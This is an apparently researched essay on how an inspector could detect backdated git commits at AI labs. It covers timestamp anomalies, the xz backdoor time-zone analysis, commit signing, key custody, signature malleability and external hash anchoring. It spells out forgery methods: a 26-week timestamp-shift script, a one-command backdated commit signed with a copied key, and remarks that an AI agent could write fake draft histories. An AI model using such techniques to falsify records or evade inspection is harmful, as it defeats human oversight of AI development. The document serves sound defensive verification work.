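The results in *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (2022) were:

| Collection | Commits | Before CVS | In the future | Earlier than a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
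| Java (GitHub) | 23.2 million | 3,612 | 11 | 13,599 (0.06%) |
| Kotlin (GitHub) | 11.0 million | 6 | 0 | 2,635 (0.02%) |
| Python (GitHub) | 5.4 million | 20 | 4 | 12,275 (0.23%) |
| SourceForge | 15.1 million | 46,266 | 75 | 65,238 (0.43%) |

At the GitHub rates, an honest lab with a million commits would have about 240 to 2,300 dated before a parent. The true rates are probably higher. Flint and colleagues left out merges, which produced too many false positives. They also removed duplicates before counting errors, but the total for Java seems to include duplicates, since it is the same as in the first study.

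The errors are spread very unevenly across projects. Only 1.4% of the Java projects had a commit dated before its parent. Twenty projects accounted for 10,103 of the errors on GitHub. Flint and colleagues give this as 59% of the total, but it is about a third by their own counts. Many of the other errors came from tools that copy commits between systems, or from review systems such as Gerrit, where developers rebase repeatedly. A lab may therefore have thousands of these errors or almost none, depending on its tools.

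Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014) found a similar rate in an older study, *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects*. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 8.7 million commits they examined, collected by March 2008, had an impossible date.

Neither study could distinguish mistakes from deliberate backdating, and a false date that looked plausible wouldn't appear in the counts. Flint and colleagues advise researchers to discard the suspicious commits or, more simply, all commits from before 2014. An inspector can't do that, because the discarded commits might be the forged ones.

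### A commit dated before its parent

A commit contains its parent's hash, so the parent must have been made first. If a commit's committer date is earlier than its parent's, at least one of the two dates is wrong, but an inspector can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

Flint and colleagues describe a commit timestamped 5:56 pm whose parent was timestamped 6:39 pm. GitHub had created and signed the child on its own servers, so the error was presumably on the developer's computer, where the parent came from. They found 864 commits that were signed by GitHub and dated earlier than a parent.

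The size of the gap helps to separate mistakes from forgeries. The median gap was 2.7 hours for Kotlin, 7.9 for Java and 11.1 for Python. Flint and colleagues suggest that gaps under a minute come from slight differences between clocks, and many gaps under a day from wrong time zones, though they call this speculation. A gap of several months needs another explanation, such as a faulty import.

In the earlier forgery, the lab moved the second of five commits back by nearly 116 days. If the first commit was less than 116 days older than the second, the altered commit is now dated earlier than its parent. To avoid this, the lab has to choose a date between those of the neighbouring commits or move the first commit back as well. On a busy branch, moving one commit from June to February means redating every ancestor made between those two dates.

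This test works only with committer dates. Rebasing can reorder commits while keeping their author dates, so author dates often run backwards for legitimate reasons. Flint and colleagues recommended in 2021 that most researchers use the author date, but in 2022 they recommended the committer date instead.

### Dates in the future or the distant past

The 11 Java commits with future dates came from three projects and were dated 2025, 2027 and 2037. The commits before and after them had believable dates, so Flint and colleagues blamed misconfigured clocks or typing errors. Some of the dates that Kolassa and colleagues removed were in the 22nd century.

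The result of this test depends on when someone runs it. A date in 2025 was impossible in 2019 but looks ordinary in December 2026. Flint and colleagues compared the Java dates with October 2019, when the collection came out, but the collection's notes indicate that the data was from 2015. Their search would have missed a false date between 2015 and October 2019.

Future dates will mostly come from broken clocks, since a lab that wants its work to look older has no reason to use them. Dates that are too early are more relevant, and the inspector can look for them by comparing each date with the founding of the lab, the start of the project and the day the named author was hired. But an early date can be genuine if the lab imported the code from an older project, or if the author wrote it before joining.

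### Offsets that don't fit the place or season

The UTC offsets in use around the world range from −1200 to +1400, so a commit with an offset of +2300 didn't come from a correctly set computer. Mismatches with the season are less obvious. California uses −0800 in winter and −0700 in summer, so if a forger changes a timestamp there from July to January but leaves the offset at −0700, the commit has a summer offset on a winter date. This mistake is most likely when someone edits the timestamp number directly, because git normally works out the right offset if the user enters a local date and time.

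An odd offset can have an innocent explanation here too. Most of Arizona uses −0700 all year, many servers run on UTC, and people travel with their laptops. If two commits by the same person have offsets from opposite sides of the world, an inspector can check whether the person had time to make the trip between commits.

### References to things that didn't exist yet

A commit dated January can't be from January if it depends on a library version released in April. Other signs of a false date include the email address of someone hired in March, an issue number that the lab's bug tracker hadn't reached by January, or the ID of a commit made later.

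The studies of GitHub found thousands of these anachronisms, nearly all of them harmless. Flint and colleagues could read the messages of 3,153 git commits dated before CVS existed. Of these, 2,847 contained a label that git-svn adds to commits it imports from Subversion. Subversion dates only from 2000, so the import had lost the real dates.

Anachronisms also arise when developers revise their work. If someone writes a change in January and amends it in April to use the new library, the author date stays in January. The inspector should therefore compare the contents with the committer date. Even this comparison can mislead if someone has run git-filter-repo, which updates the commit IDs cited in old messages but keeps both dates. A message dated 2020 may then cite an ID that did not exist until 2025.

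### Time zones in the xz backdoor commits

XZ Utils is compression software that most Linux systems include. In early 2024 a maintainer using the name Jia Tan added a backdoor to it, which another developer discovered in late March. Nobody knew who Jia Tan was, so developers searched the project's history for clues. On 10 April, Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted the offsets in Jia Tan's commits:

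| Offset | As author | As committer |
|---|---|---|
| +0800 | 676 | 690 |
| +0300 | 10 | 0 |
| +0200 | 4 | 4 |

China, Singapore and Western Australia, among others, use +0800. All the +0300 dates fell between June and October and all the +0200 dates between November and March, which fits a place that uses daylight saving time. Colomar suspected that Jia Tan lived in China and had occasionally travelled to an intelligence agency, probably in Israel. But two of the dates, both on 27 June 2023, were only an hour and a half apart in real time, though their offsets differed by five hours. Colomar took this as a sign that at least two people used the account.

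Later that day, Colomar listed more than a dozen countries and territories that fit the same seasonal pattern. One was Finland, the home of Lasse Collin, who created xz. Hess (2024) pointed out in a reply that Collin was the committer of many of the odd commits, so they would naturally have the offset of Collin's computer.

Collin confirmed that there were "mundane explanations". The *xz backdoor* page on the Tukaani project's website dates the finished version of Collin's review of the commits to 29 May 2024. In the review, Collin mentions putting commits in another person's name with permission and using `git rebase --reset-author-date`. Either could leave Jia Tan's name beside a time and offset from Finland.

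This didn't explain the four +0200 dates on commits where Jia Tan was the committer. Colomar thought the attacker had probably leaked a real location by mistake, because someone who expected the backdoor to stay secret had no reason to plant clues for investigators. The computer might still have been set up to mislead people in some other operation. Bachmeyer (2024) replied that competent intelligence services prepare false trails in advance, and that an attacker could choose the time zone of a country everyone would suspect.

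A day later, Colomar found a simpler explanation with the help of a script Bachmeyer had written. The same change by Collin appeared in two commits dated 5 March 2024:

| Commit | Author date | Committer | Committer date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3007e74e | 23:21:26 +0200 | Lasse Collin | 23:23:16 +0200 |
| 6e97b299 | 23:21:26 +0200 | Jia Tan | 23:21:26 +0200 |

Jia Tan apparently rebased Collin's work with `--committer-date-is-author-date`, which copied Collin's time and offset onto the committer line. As a result, Jia Tan's copy looks almost two minutes older than Collin's version. The offsets were probably neither a leak nor a planted clue, the two explanations people had debated.

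Another oddity was that four commits by two authors had identical timestamps, which might suggest that a script had made them. Colomar got a similar result by hand in a test repository. Reusing a commit message copied the author date from one commit to the next, and a rebase then gave both the same committer date.

None of this reveals where Jia Tan was, because anyone can set a computer to +0800. Bachmeyer therefore ignored the offsets and looked at the timestamps, arguing that working hours are harder to fake than a time zone. About 85% of the commits fell between 12:00 and 17:00 UTC, which is 8 pm to 1 am in the +0800 zone. Without 2024, the share is 91%. Bachmeyer thought these were unlikely office hours and suspected that Jia Tan was elsewhere, but considered this a weak indicator. The pattern also fits a volunteer in East Asia who programs in the evenings.

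Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the malicious commits of late February and early March 2024 were made at unusual times for Jia Tan. It suggests that a second person may have used the account, Jia Tan may have been in a hurry, or a team may have been at work, but the times alone don't show which explanation is right.

A lab could fake working hours more easily than Jia Tan could, because it can write the whole commit history afterwards on its own server. Jia Tan pushed to GitHub, where outsiders could see new commits soon after they arrived, so the commit dates had to stay close to the real ones.

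Defected, a program that searches git histories for suspicious changes of time zone, shows what happens when software applies such a test automatically. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor* reports that it flagged three people in the xz repository:

| Author | Commits | Changes of time zone |
|---|---|---|
| Lasse Collin | 2,102 | 36 |
| Jia Tan | 449 | 14 |
| Jonathan Nieder | 9 | 4 |

Two of the three were innocent, and one of them was the git developer who had answered Terry Lin's question about dates. The program also found two physically impossible journeys by Jia Tan. Both involve the offset of Collin's computer, so they were probably by-products of Collin's editing, though the program's makers present them as warning signs that maintainers could have noticed. The program apparently identified the right person from misleading evidence.

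### Why consistent dates prove little

The order tests check only that no commit is older than its parents or newer than today. A failed test can show that a date is wrong, but false dates that meet both conditions will pass.

Suppose a ban on a training method takes effect in May 2026, and a lab in California develops the method anyway in July and August, in a new repository. A script can move all the dates back by 26 weeks:

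```
new timestamp = old timestamp − 15,724,800 + 3,600
new offset    = −0800 instead of −0700
```

The time between each commit and its parent stays the same, so the order is still right. Because the shift is a whole number of weeks, the weekdays don't change either. The extra 3,600 seconds make up for the change from summer to winter time, so work done at 10 am still appears at 10 am. After the script has recomputed the IDs, the whole project seems to be from the previous winter.

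One small flaw in this version is that anything the lab did on Thursday 2 July is now dated New Year's Day. An inspector might notice a lot of activity on a public holiday, but some people work on holidays, and the lab could move those commits by a day. Backdating work in an existing repository takes more effort, because the lab also has to deal with all the commits the work was built on.

How much the inspector should learn from a clean result depends on how careful forgers are:

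```
odds of forgery after a pass = odds before × (share of forgers who pass ÷ share of honest labs that pass)
```

A lab passes this check if it can explain every contradiction the inspector finds. If nearly all honest labs pass but half of forgers make a mistake they can't explain, a pass roughly halves the odds that the lab forged its dates. If all forgers run the same tests first and fix their mistakes, a pass doesn't change the odds. The tests are public and take minutes to run, so a forging lab that controls its whole history should be able to pass. An employee who backdates a single commit without the lab's help is more likely to be caught, because they can't easily redate everyone else's work.

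Statistical tests have the same weakness. Kolassa and colleagues found that 44.8% of commits came within an hour of the same person's previous one, and that gaps of about 24 hours were unusually common, presumably because people commit at similar times each day. A script that spaced its commits evenly would stand out, but a forger can copy the gaps from a real developer's history, and the 26-week shift preserves the gaps in the lab's own history.

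The contents of a commit history are harder to fake convincingly than the dates. A believable history includes drafts, mistakes and later corrections, and no commit can refer to anything from after its stated date. A lab that backdates real work already has the drafts and only needs to remove the anachronisms. If the lab invents the history, it has to create the drafts too, but an AI agent that can write the finished code could presumably also write a series of rough versions.

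*SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents understand a project's history, had to solve part of a forger's problem, because agents could cheat if a case contained clues from after its cut-off date. It used automated checks to keep out later evidence, and people reviewed all 1,661 cases for indirect clues to the answers. A lab with many backdated commits would need to be just as thorough, because an inspector, who could use an AI to search for anachronisms, would need to find only one that the lab couldn't explain.

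## What a signature on a commit proves

Anyone can type a name or a date into a commit, but adding a digital signature takes a secret key. A valid signature proves that someone with that key approved the exact text of the commit. It doesn't prove who used the key, who wrote the code or when they wrote it. If a lab issues its employees' keys and keeps copies, it can sign a commit in any employee's name and with any date.

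### The text that a signature covers

A public-key signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer gives out. A program computes the signature from the private key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If a single byte of the message changes, the check fails. Producing a signature that passes without the private key should take more computation than anyone can do. But a public key is only a string of digits, so someone still has to vouch that it belongs to Jane Doe.

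The command `git commit -S` makes a signed commit. Git writes the commit's text as usual, signs it, and inserts the signature after the committer line in a header named `gpgsig`:

```
tree (ID of the top-level directory)
parent (ID of the previous commit)
author Jane Doe <jane@example.com> 1768514400 -0800
committer Jane Doe <jane@example.com> 1768514400 -0800
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE-----
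 (several lines of encoded data)
 -----END SSH SIGNATURE-----

Speed up data loading
```

The signature covers the whole commit except itself. Git then computes the object ID from the whole commit, including the signature.

The signature also covers every file and all earlier history through the hash chain, which makes it harder for an intruder to rewrite commits. The forged chain of five commits passed `git fsck`, but if the original commits had been signed, a forger without the keys could not have produced valid signatures for the four replacements.

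The signer is normally the committer. If Junio Hamano had signed the commit with Dave Watson's documentation fix, the signature would show that someone with Hamano's key had accepted the fix, but it would be no evidence about Watson. A signature by Watson on an earlier version would not have carried over to Hamano's new commit. A project that rebases contributions before merging them loses its authors' signatures in the same way.

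### Who issues the keys and who sets the time

Git supports three signature formats: OpenPGP, SSH and S/MIME. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, uses the S/MIME format but handles keys and times differently.

| Type | Who vouches for the key | Time in the signature | Who sets the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP | The user, and anyone who signs the user's key | Yes | The signer's computer |
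| SSH | Whoever keeps the list of accepted keys | No | Nobody |
| S/MIME | A certificate authority, which can be the employer's | Usually | The signer's computer, unless an outside service adds a timestamp |
| Sigstore | Sigstore's certificate authority, after the user logs in | Yes, in a certificate and a log entry | Sigstore's servers |

Git uses OpenPGP signatures by default. Users create their own keys, usually with GnuPG, which puts the current time into each signature. An inspector can compare this time with the committer date, since the two are normally seconds apart. A gap of months suggests that someone entered an old date and forgot about the signature, although rebasing with `--committer-date-is-author-date` can also cause one. A more careful forger can use GnuPG's `--faked-system-time` option to make the two times match.

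Since 2021 developers have also been able to sign commits with SSH keys, which many already use to log in to servers. Git checks these signatures against a file that lists names and public keys. The file can also limit a key to certain dates. An SSH signature doesn't record when it was made, so git compares those limits with the committer date. If Doe's key expired in June, a lab could still use it in December by dating the commit in May, and git would accept the signature.

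With S/MIME, a certificate authority issues a certificate that links a public key to a name and email address. Large companies often run their own authority for staff, in which case the certificate proves only that the company says the key is Doe's.

Gitsign, Sigstore's tool for git, makes a temporary signing key. The developer logs in through a service such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid for ten minutes. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) explains that Gitsign also records the commit's ID in an append-only public log, so that people can verify the commit after the certificate expires. A lab that runs its employees' login accounts could log in as Doe and obtain a certificate in Doe's name, but it couldn't make Sigstore's servers issue an old timestamp unless it ran its own copy of Sigstore. Companies may prefer to run their own copy to keep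 staff email addresses out of a public log.

### The "Verified" mark

GitHub shows a "Verified" mark beside a commit if the signature matches a key registered to the committer's account and the account's owner has confirmed the committer's email address. GitHub doesn't require a signature from the author. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* reports that when the author and committer differ, the mark changes to "Partially verified" if the author has turned on a setting named vigilant mode. Otherwise it remains "Verified", so a developer can sign a commit that falsely credits a colleague and still get the "Verified" mark.

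Vigilant mode also makes GitHub label a user's unsigned commits "Unverified". Without it, unsigned commits have no label, and a reader has to notice its absence. A missing label was one of the clues in the trivy-action attack.

When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub makes the commit and signs it with its own key. The verified mark then depends on GitHub's record of who was logged in. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* warns that an intruder who controlled a server that signs commits this way could alter the edit before the server signed it, and the commit would still appear as verified. A lab that runs its own forge has the same control over its server. Its administrators could also register a new key to any employee's account.

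Ginesin reports that GitHub checks a commit's signature only once and stores the result under the commit's ID, so the commit stays "Verified" even after the owner replaces or revokes the key. This keeps old history valid when people change keys, but the mark doesn't show an inspector whether a key is still trusted. Running `git verify-commit` on an independent machine with a separately obtained list of keys is safer.

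### How many commits have signatures

The study of 60 repositories chose 15 popular projects in each of four fields and examined five years of commits, starting a year before vigilant mode arrived in April 2021. It left out commits made by bots or on GitHub's website, because GitHub's automatic signatures would have hidden what developers do themselves. Only about 10% of the remaining commits were verified:

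| Field | Verified commits |
|---|---|
| Security | 28.35% |
| Web development | 12.77% |
| Databases | 5.95% |
| Machine learning | 2.55% |

The share rose in the year after GitHub introduced vigilant mode and then fell steadily. These figures count GitHub's marks, so a commit signed with a key that GitHub didn't know would count as unverified. With 15 projects in each field, the habits of a few busy projects could also strongly affect the percentages.

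The low signing rate for machine learning projects is the most relevant here, because they are the closest to an AI lab's code. An unsigned commit in such code is no reason for suspicion. A company can require signatures on its own server, and an inspection agreement could require them too, but inspectors would find few signatures in history from before the requirement.

### Signing when the lab holds the keys

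Suppose a lab keeps a copy of Doe's SSH key in `/keys/jane`. An administrator could make a backdated commit in Doe's name with one command:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="1768514400 -0800" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="1768514400 -0800" \
git -c user.name="Jane Doe" -c user.email=jane@example.com \
    -c gpg.format=ssh -c user.signingKey=/keys/jane \
    commit -S -m "Speed up data loading"
```

The commit is dated 15 January 2026 and has a valid signature. Doe might be on holiday or have left the company. An inspector can't tell from the signature whether Doe made it in January.

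Signing also adds little time to rewriting a whole history. One processor core can make tens of thousands of Ed25519 signatures (a common type) per second, so a script that signs commits directly can sign a million replacements in about a minute. Starting a separate signing program for each commit would take longer, but a lab has plenty of processors.

An AI agent can sign commits with a developer's key without intending to deceive anyone. Many developers set `commit.gpgSign` so that git signs every commit, and keep the key unlocked while they work. When an agent commits on a computer set up this way, the commit has the developer's name and signature, even though the developer may not have read the code.

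Signatures are more useful against a single employee. Someone who has only their own key can't sign as Doe, so an unexpected signature from Doe's key narrows the search to people and programs that could use it. But if the lab has copies of everyone's keys, Doe can plausibly deny making a signed commit, and the inspector can't use the signature to refute the denial.

### Keeping the keys out of the lab's hands

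An inspection agreement could restrict how employees sign. The most obvious measures are hardware tokens, advance registration of keys and a required touch:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Each employee holds a hardware token containing the private key | The lab copying the key and signing without the token | The lab can make another key in the employee's name, or borrow the token |
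| The inspector registers each public key in advance | The lab introducing a new key for an employee later | The lab may have a copy of the registered private key, and its user can still choose old dates |
| The token requires a touch for every signature | Software signing unattended | A person can touch it without reading the code, or a machine can press it |

A hardware token is a small device that signs internally and doesn't let the private key out. Some tokens also accept a key made elsewhere, and the lab may have kept a copy of such a key. The inspector should therefore watch employees create their keys inside the tokens, or ask for a manufacturer's certificate that the keys were created there, which some tokens can supply.

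If Doe creates a key in front of the inspector in March and the inspector writes down the public half, any signature made with that key dates from March or later. A commit dated January and signed with that key was therefore either backdated or signed after it was written. The registered key doesn't establish a latest date, because Doe could sign a commit in December and date it April. Registration also can't authenticate anything that employees signed with earlier keys, so it has to start before the period the inspector cares about.

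Git uses OpenSSH for SSH signatures, and OpenSSH works with tokens that follow FIDO, a standard for logging in to websites. By default, these tokens need a touch for each signature, and the signed data records the touch. Many also include a counter that rises with every signature. If Doe's commit dated January has a count of 912 and one dated March has 640, Doe's token signed the January commit later. Git doesn't display the counter, so the inspector would have to decode it from the signature.

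Even with all three measures, the lab can order an employee to sign something. Most tokens have no screen, and the computer sends them only a hash, so an employee who touches one has to trust the computer about what they are approving. Someone who supervises several AI agents might touch the token a hundred times a day. Each touch would prove that a person was present, but not that they had reviewed the code.

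### A second valid ID for a signed commit

A signature can also weaken the link between a commit and its ID. Ginesin showed that someone without the private key can alter the signature of an existing commit so that it stays valid. The files, parents, names, dates and message are the same, but the object ID is different because it covers the signature. The method depends on the type of signature:

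| Signature | Change | Accepted on the user's computer | Accepted by GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPGP with ECDSA | Replace one number with its counterpart | Yes | Yes |
| OpenPGP with RSA or EdDSA | Add data to an unprotected part | Yes | Yes |
| S/MIME | Write a length in a longer form | No | Yes |

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. Each elliptic curve used for signing has a fixed public number *n*, and if (*r*, *s*) is valid, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*). The check computes a point on the curve and uses only its horizontal coordinate. Changing *s* to *n* − *s* reflects the point across the horizontal axis, which leaves that coordinate unchanged. If *n* were 23 and *s* were 5, the forger would replace 5 with 18.

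RSA and EdDSA signatures don't allow this arithmetic. But the OpenPGP format has an area for advisory notes that the signature doesn't protect, and programs must ignore notes of a type they don't recognise. Ginesin added a note of an experimental type. The S/MIME method changes how the file encodes a length. The rules require the shortest form, so 32 should take one byte, but GitHub also accepts a two-byte form, which GnuPG's S/MIME program rejects.

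GitHub marked the altered commits "Verified" too. When the original commit and its altered version were on separate branches, GitHub showed each branch as one commit ahead of the other and one behind, although the files were identical. The paper doesn't test SSH signatures. The ECDSA method should also work on some of them, because it relies on ECDSA's arithmetic rather than the OpenPGP format.

According to Ginesin, the attack gives one commit two IDs. It isn't a hash collision, in which two commits share one ID, so moving to SHA-256 doesn't prevent it. An attacker also needs a way to get people to accept the twin, such as a fork or a mirror. Anyone who already has the full ID of the original is safe, because the twin has a different ID. The attack preserves only the newest signature in a chain, because later commits have to change their parent lines, which invalidates their signatures.

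The inspector's recorded head hash therefore still works. The lab gains little from the method because it can sign again with its keys, or change a letter in the message if it only wants a new ID. But the paper gives the lab an innocent explanation for a missing hash, which is that someone without access to the keys altered a signature. The inspector can test this by demanding the original of the first commit where the histories diverge and comparing it with its replacement, with the `gpgsig` headers removed from both. If anything else differs, the explanation is false.

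### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a statement with Anthropic three days later, OpenAI said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

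The weaknesses may affect the keys that developers use to sign commits. Ed25519, a form of EdDSA, is the default for new SSH keys, and Gitsign uses ECDSA on the P-256 curve. Many FIDO tokens support only these two. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the NSA's list of algorithms for organisations to look for in their systems. The list names EdDSA and covers P-256 under "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521", but it doesn't include RSA. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

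The wording alone is weak evidence for this. The list gives examples of algorithms outside the NSA's two approved suites, and P-256 has been outside them since 2015. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* objects that this doesn't explain the mention of EdDSA. But EdDSA isn't in either suite, according to the tables in Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) and Stern (2026). In Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi says that a break of 256-bit curves "remains a hypothesis".

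Other evidence makes the hypothesis more likely. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a "reliable source" that P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than expected. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027. Mozilla's engineers assume that well-funded governments may now be able to break at least one widely used public-key system, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. They don't believe that P-384 or 4,096-bit RSA is at immediate risk.

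The cost of an attack is unknown. MeriTalk reports that US agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) relays speculation that 256-bit curves offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, which would make an attack trillions of times cheaper. He estimates the cost at around $100 million, with a range from $10 million to $1 billion.

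None of this makes forgery easier for a lab that already has its employees' keys. It matters for the hardware tokens, because a token can't protect a private key that someone can compute from the public one. At Cook's price, borrowing Doe's token would be much cheaper for a lab. But attacks tend to improve, and two of the companies that inspectors would most want to visit know more about this one than the public does. An inspection agreement written now should avoid 256-bit curves. Valsorda recommends new SSH keys that combine Ed25519 with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, and OpenSSH 10.6 supports them. Git leaves SSH signing to OpenSSH, so these keys should work for commits.

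The hashes are probably safe. OpenAI and Anthropic said that their findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of these, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256, so a general method of attacking those functions would probably have affected it. The companies didn't mention hash functions, so this is an inference, and it is stronger for second preimages than for collisions because SLH-DSA is designed to stay secure even if attackers can find collisions. UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition* adds some support, since the advisory it covers still lists SHA-384 and SHA-512, which are closely related to SHA-256, as approved.

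The warnings also give labs a good reason to replace their keys. The NSA wants organisations to reissue certificates and re-sign their software with new algorithms, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If a lab also re-signs its old commits, they all get new IDs, as in a conversion to SHA-256. The inspector should therefore again require the lab to keep the originals. The inspector should also record the old public keys before the change and watch employees create the new ones.

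## Dating commits with hashes held outside the lab

An inspector can date a lab's commits without relying on the lab's clocks or keys if the two sides exchange short values at known times. When the inspector receives the hash of a head commit, that commit and all its ancestors must already exist. When the inspector issues a random value and the lab puts it in a commit, that commit and all its descendants must be newer than the value. An anchor is a hash or random value whose date someone outside the lab can vouch for. Anchors before and after a commit give an interval in which the lab made it, but not the exact time.

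### Earliest and latest possible dates

The method comes from research on dating digital documents. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) took as their model the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages and regular notary stamps help inventors prove when they had an idea. A digital file has no pages to examine for tampering, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself.

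*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) sets out two requirements for dating a document. To show that a document was made after a certain moment, its maker has to include something that nobody could have predicted before then. For example, a photograph of someone holding today's newspaper can't be from yesterday. To show that it was made before a certain moment, its maker has to use it to cause an event that other people observe, such as the postmarking of a sealed envelope.

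In git, a commit that contains the inspector's long random value must be newer than that value, because nobody could have guessed it in advance. The head hash sets the latest possible date, since the head commit and its ancestors must have existed by the time the inspector received it.

The two bounds prevent opposite lies about when work was done. A lab that did banned work in July can't hide it in a history whose hash the inspector received in May. If the lab did the work during a ban, it can't add the work to that period's history later, and it can't pass off the old commits as new once the ban ends.

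The latest possible date applies to everything in a commit, including its files, but the earliest possible date applies only to the commit objects, because a file in an October commit could be years old. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that if any time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody backdated the document. In their example of a telephone exchange that links each call to the one before, the stamp is part of the event, but a developer can write a program in August and commit it in October.

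### A week in October 2026

Suppose a lab in California and an inspector make their first exchange at 09:00 on Monday 12 October 2026. The inspector generates a 128-bit random value on a separate machine, and the lab puts it in a commit with no other changes:

```
git commit --allow-empty -m "Inspection value: 7c1e09d4b85af3621d90e6472fb8a35c"
```

A week later, the inspector collects the head hash:

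| Event | Time | Who can vouch for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector issues the value | Monday 12 October, 09:00 | Inspector |
| Lab commits the value (commit A) | Monday 12 October, 09:20 | Only the lab |
| Jane Doe commits a change (commit X) | Wednesday 14 October, 09:12 | Only the lab |
| Inspector receives the head hash (commit H) | Monday 19 October, 09:00 | Inspector |

The committer line of Doe's commit ends with `1791994320 -0700`, which is 09:12 on the Wednesday. To test this, the inspector replaces the letters in these commands with the real commit IDs:

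```
git --no-replace-objects merge-base --is-ancestor A X
git --no-replace-objects merge-base --is-ancestor X H
```

Each command prints nothing and returns 0 if the first commit is an ancestor of the second. If both return 0, the lab made X between 09:00 on 12 October and 09:00 on 19 October. Wednesday morning is within that interval, but the lab could have made the commit at another time, such as Sunday evening, and entered Wednesday's date. The inspector should report the seven-day interval as established and the time on Wednesday as the lab's claim. If X were dated 8 or 21 October, the inspector would know that the date was wrong.

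If Doe started a branch on 9 October and didn't merge the main branch into it before making X, then A isn't an ancestor of X. The head hash still gives a latest date for X, but the random value gives no earliest date. Merging Doe's branch later doesn't help, because only the merge commit is then a descendant of A. The lab can avoid this problem with a `prepare-commit-msg` hook, a script that git runs to add the current value to every commit message.

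### Collecting hashes every day

If the exchange took place every morning at 09:00, Doe's commit would normally contain Wednesday's value and Thursday's head hash would cover the commit, which would shorten the interval from seven days to one. If Doe's laptop hadn't received Wednesday's value by 09:12, the commit would contain Tuesday's value and the interval would be two days.

This precision matters most when a rule changes, and one well-timed collection can then be more useful than a year of daily ones. Suppose a ban took effect at midnight at the start of Thursday 15 October. Neither weekly nor daily anchors can show whether Doe made the commit before the ban, because even the 24-hour interval between daily anchors extends nine hours past midnight. An extra head hash collected at midnight would show that the commit came before the ban, if the hash covered it.

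Daily collection also gives the lab less time to tidy its records. Under the weekly schedule, it could run a banned experiment on Tuesday, realise on Saturday that the commits were incriminating, and replace them before Monday. Haber and Stornetta suggested that companies stamp all their documents routinely, so that by the time anyone knows which are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. They called such documents "tamper-unpredictable".

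A year of daily values and hashes takes up less than 25 kilobytes per repository, so storage is a smaller burden than making the exchange reliably. A network failure or a forgotten upload leaves a gap that someone has to investigate, and a daily schedule has seven times as many chances for this as a weekly one. Software can automate most of the exchange, as long as the inspector's copy goes to a machine outside the lab.

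A lab with thousands of repositories can send a single hash that covers them all. Bayer and colleagues proposed combining hashes in a tree, now usually called a Merkle tree. The lab hashes the repository hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, remains. To prove later that a particular repository was included, the lab supplies the other hash needed at each level, which means ten hashes for 1,000 repositories. Collecting the root automatically every day, and again whenever a rule takes effect, would give most of the benefit with little effort.

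### Dates that other governments can check

So far, the dates depend on the inspector's records. A lab accused of backdating could claim that the inspector wrote down the wrong day, and the other treaty members would have to decide whom to believe.

Public random values solve part of this problem. The US standards agency NIST has a prototype beacon that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value has a number, a time and a signature, and includes the hash of the previous one, so even NIST can't change an old value without detection. A lab could put these values in its commits instead of the inspector's, and any government could look up their dates.

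A rival government might not trust an American agency. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes a beacon that no single organisation controls. NIST measures pairs of entangled photons, the University of Colorado processes the results, and an outside service supplies more random numbers. The parties include hashes from each other's records in their own, so anyone who alters an old record also has to rewrite everyone else's. Inspectorates from several countries could exchange hashes in the same way.

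Head hashes need an outside witness too. Haber and Stornetta first considered a service that keeps a dated copy of every document, but the service could read the documents and would need a lot of storage. Sending only a hash solves both problems. The service adds the date, signs the result and returns it to the client as a certificate. To stop the service from signing false dates, they linked the certificates:

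1. Certificate 57 contains the client's hash, the time, the details of request 56 and a hash that covers the earlier links.
2. When request 58 arrives, the service tells client 57 who sent it.
3. Anyone who doubts certificate 57 can ask clients 56 and 58 for theirs and check that all three agree.

The service can't insert a backdated certificate between 57 and 58, because client 58 already has one that refers to 57. It can't postdate a certificate either, because the certificate would have to include requests the service hasn't received. It can only cheat by inventing a chain of certificates, with enough false clients to satisfy whoever checks the chain.

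Git commits form a similar chain, but the lab holds all of it, whereas the certificates are spread among clients who have no reason to help with a forgery. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing the root of a hash tree in a newspaper each day, since libraries in many places would keep copies. An inspectorate could publish the roots it collects in the same way.

### Timestamp authorities

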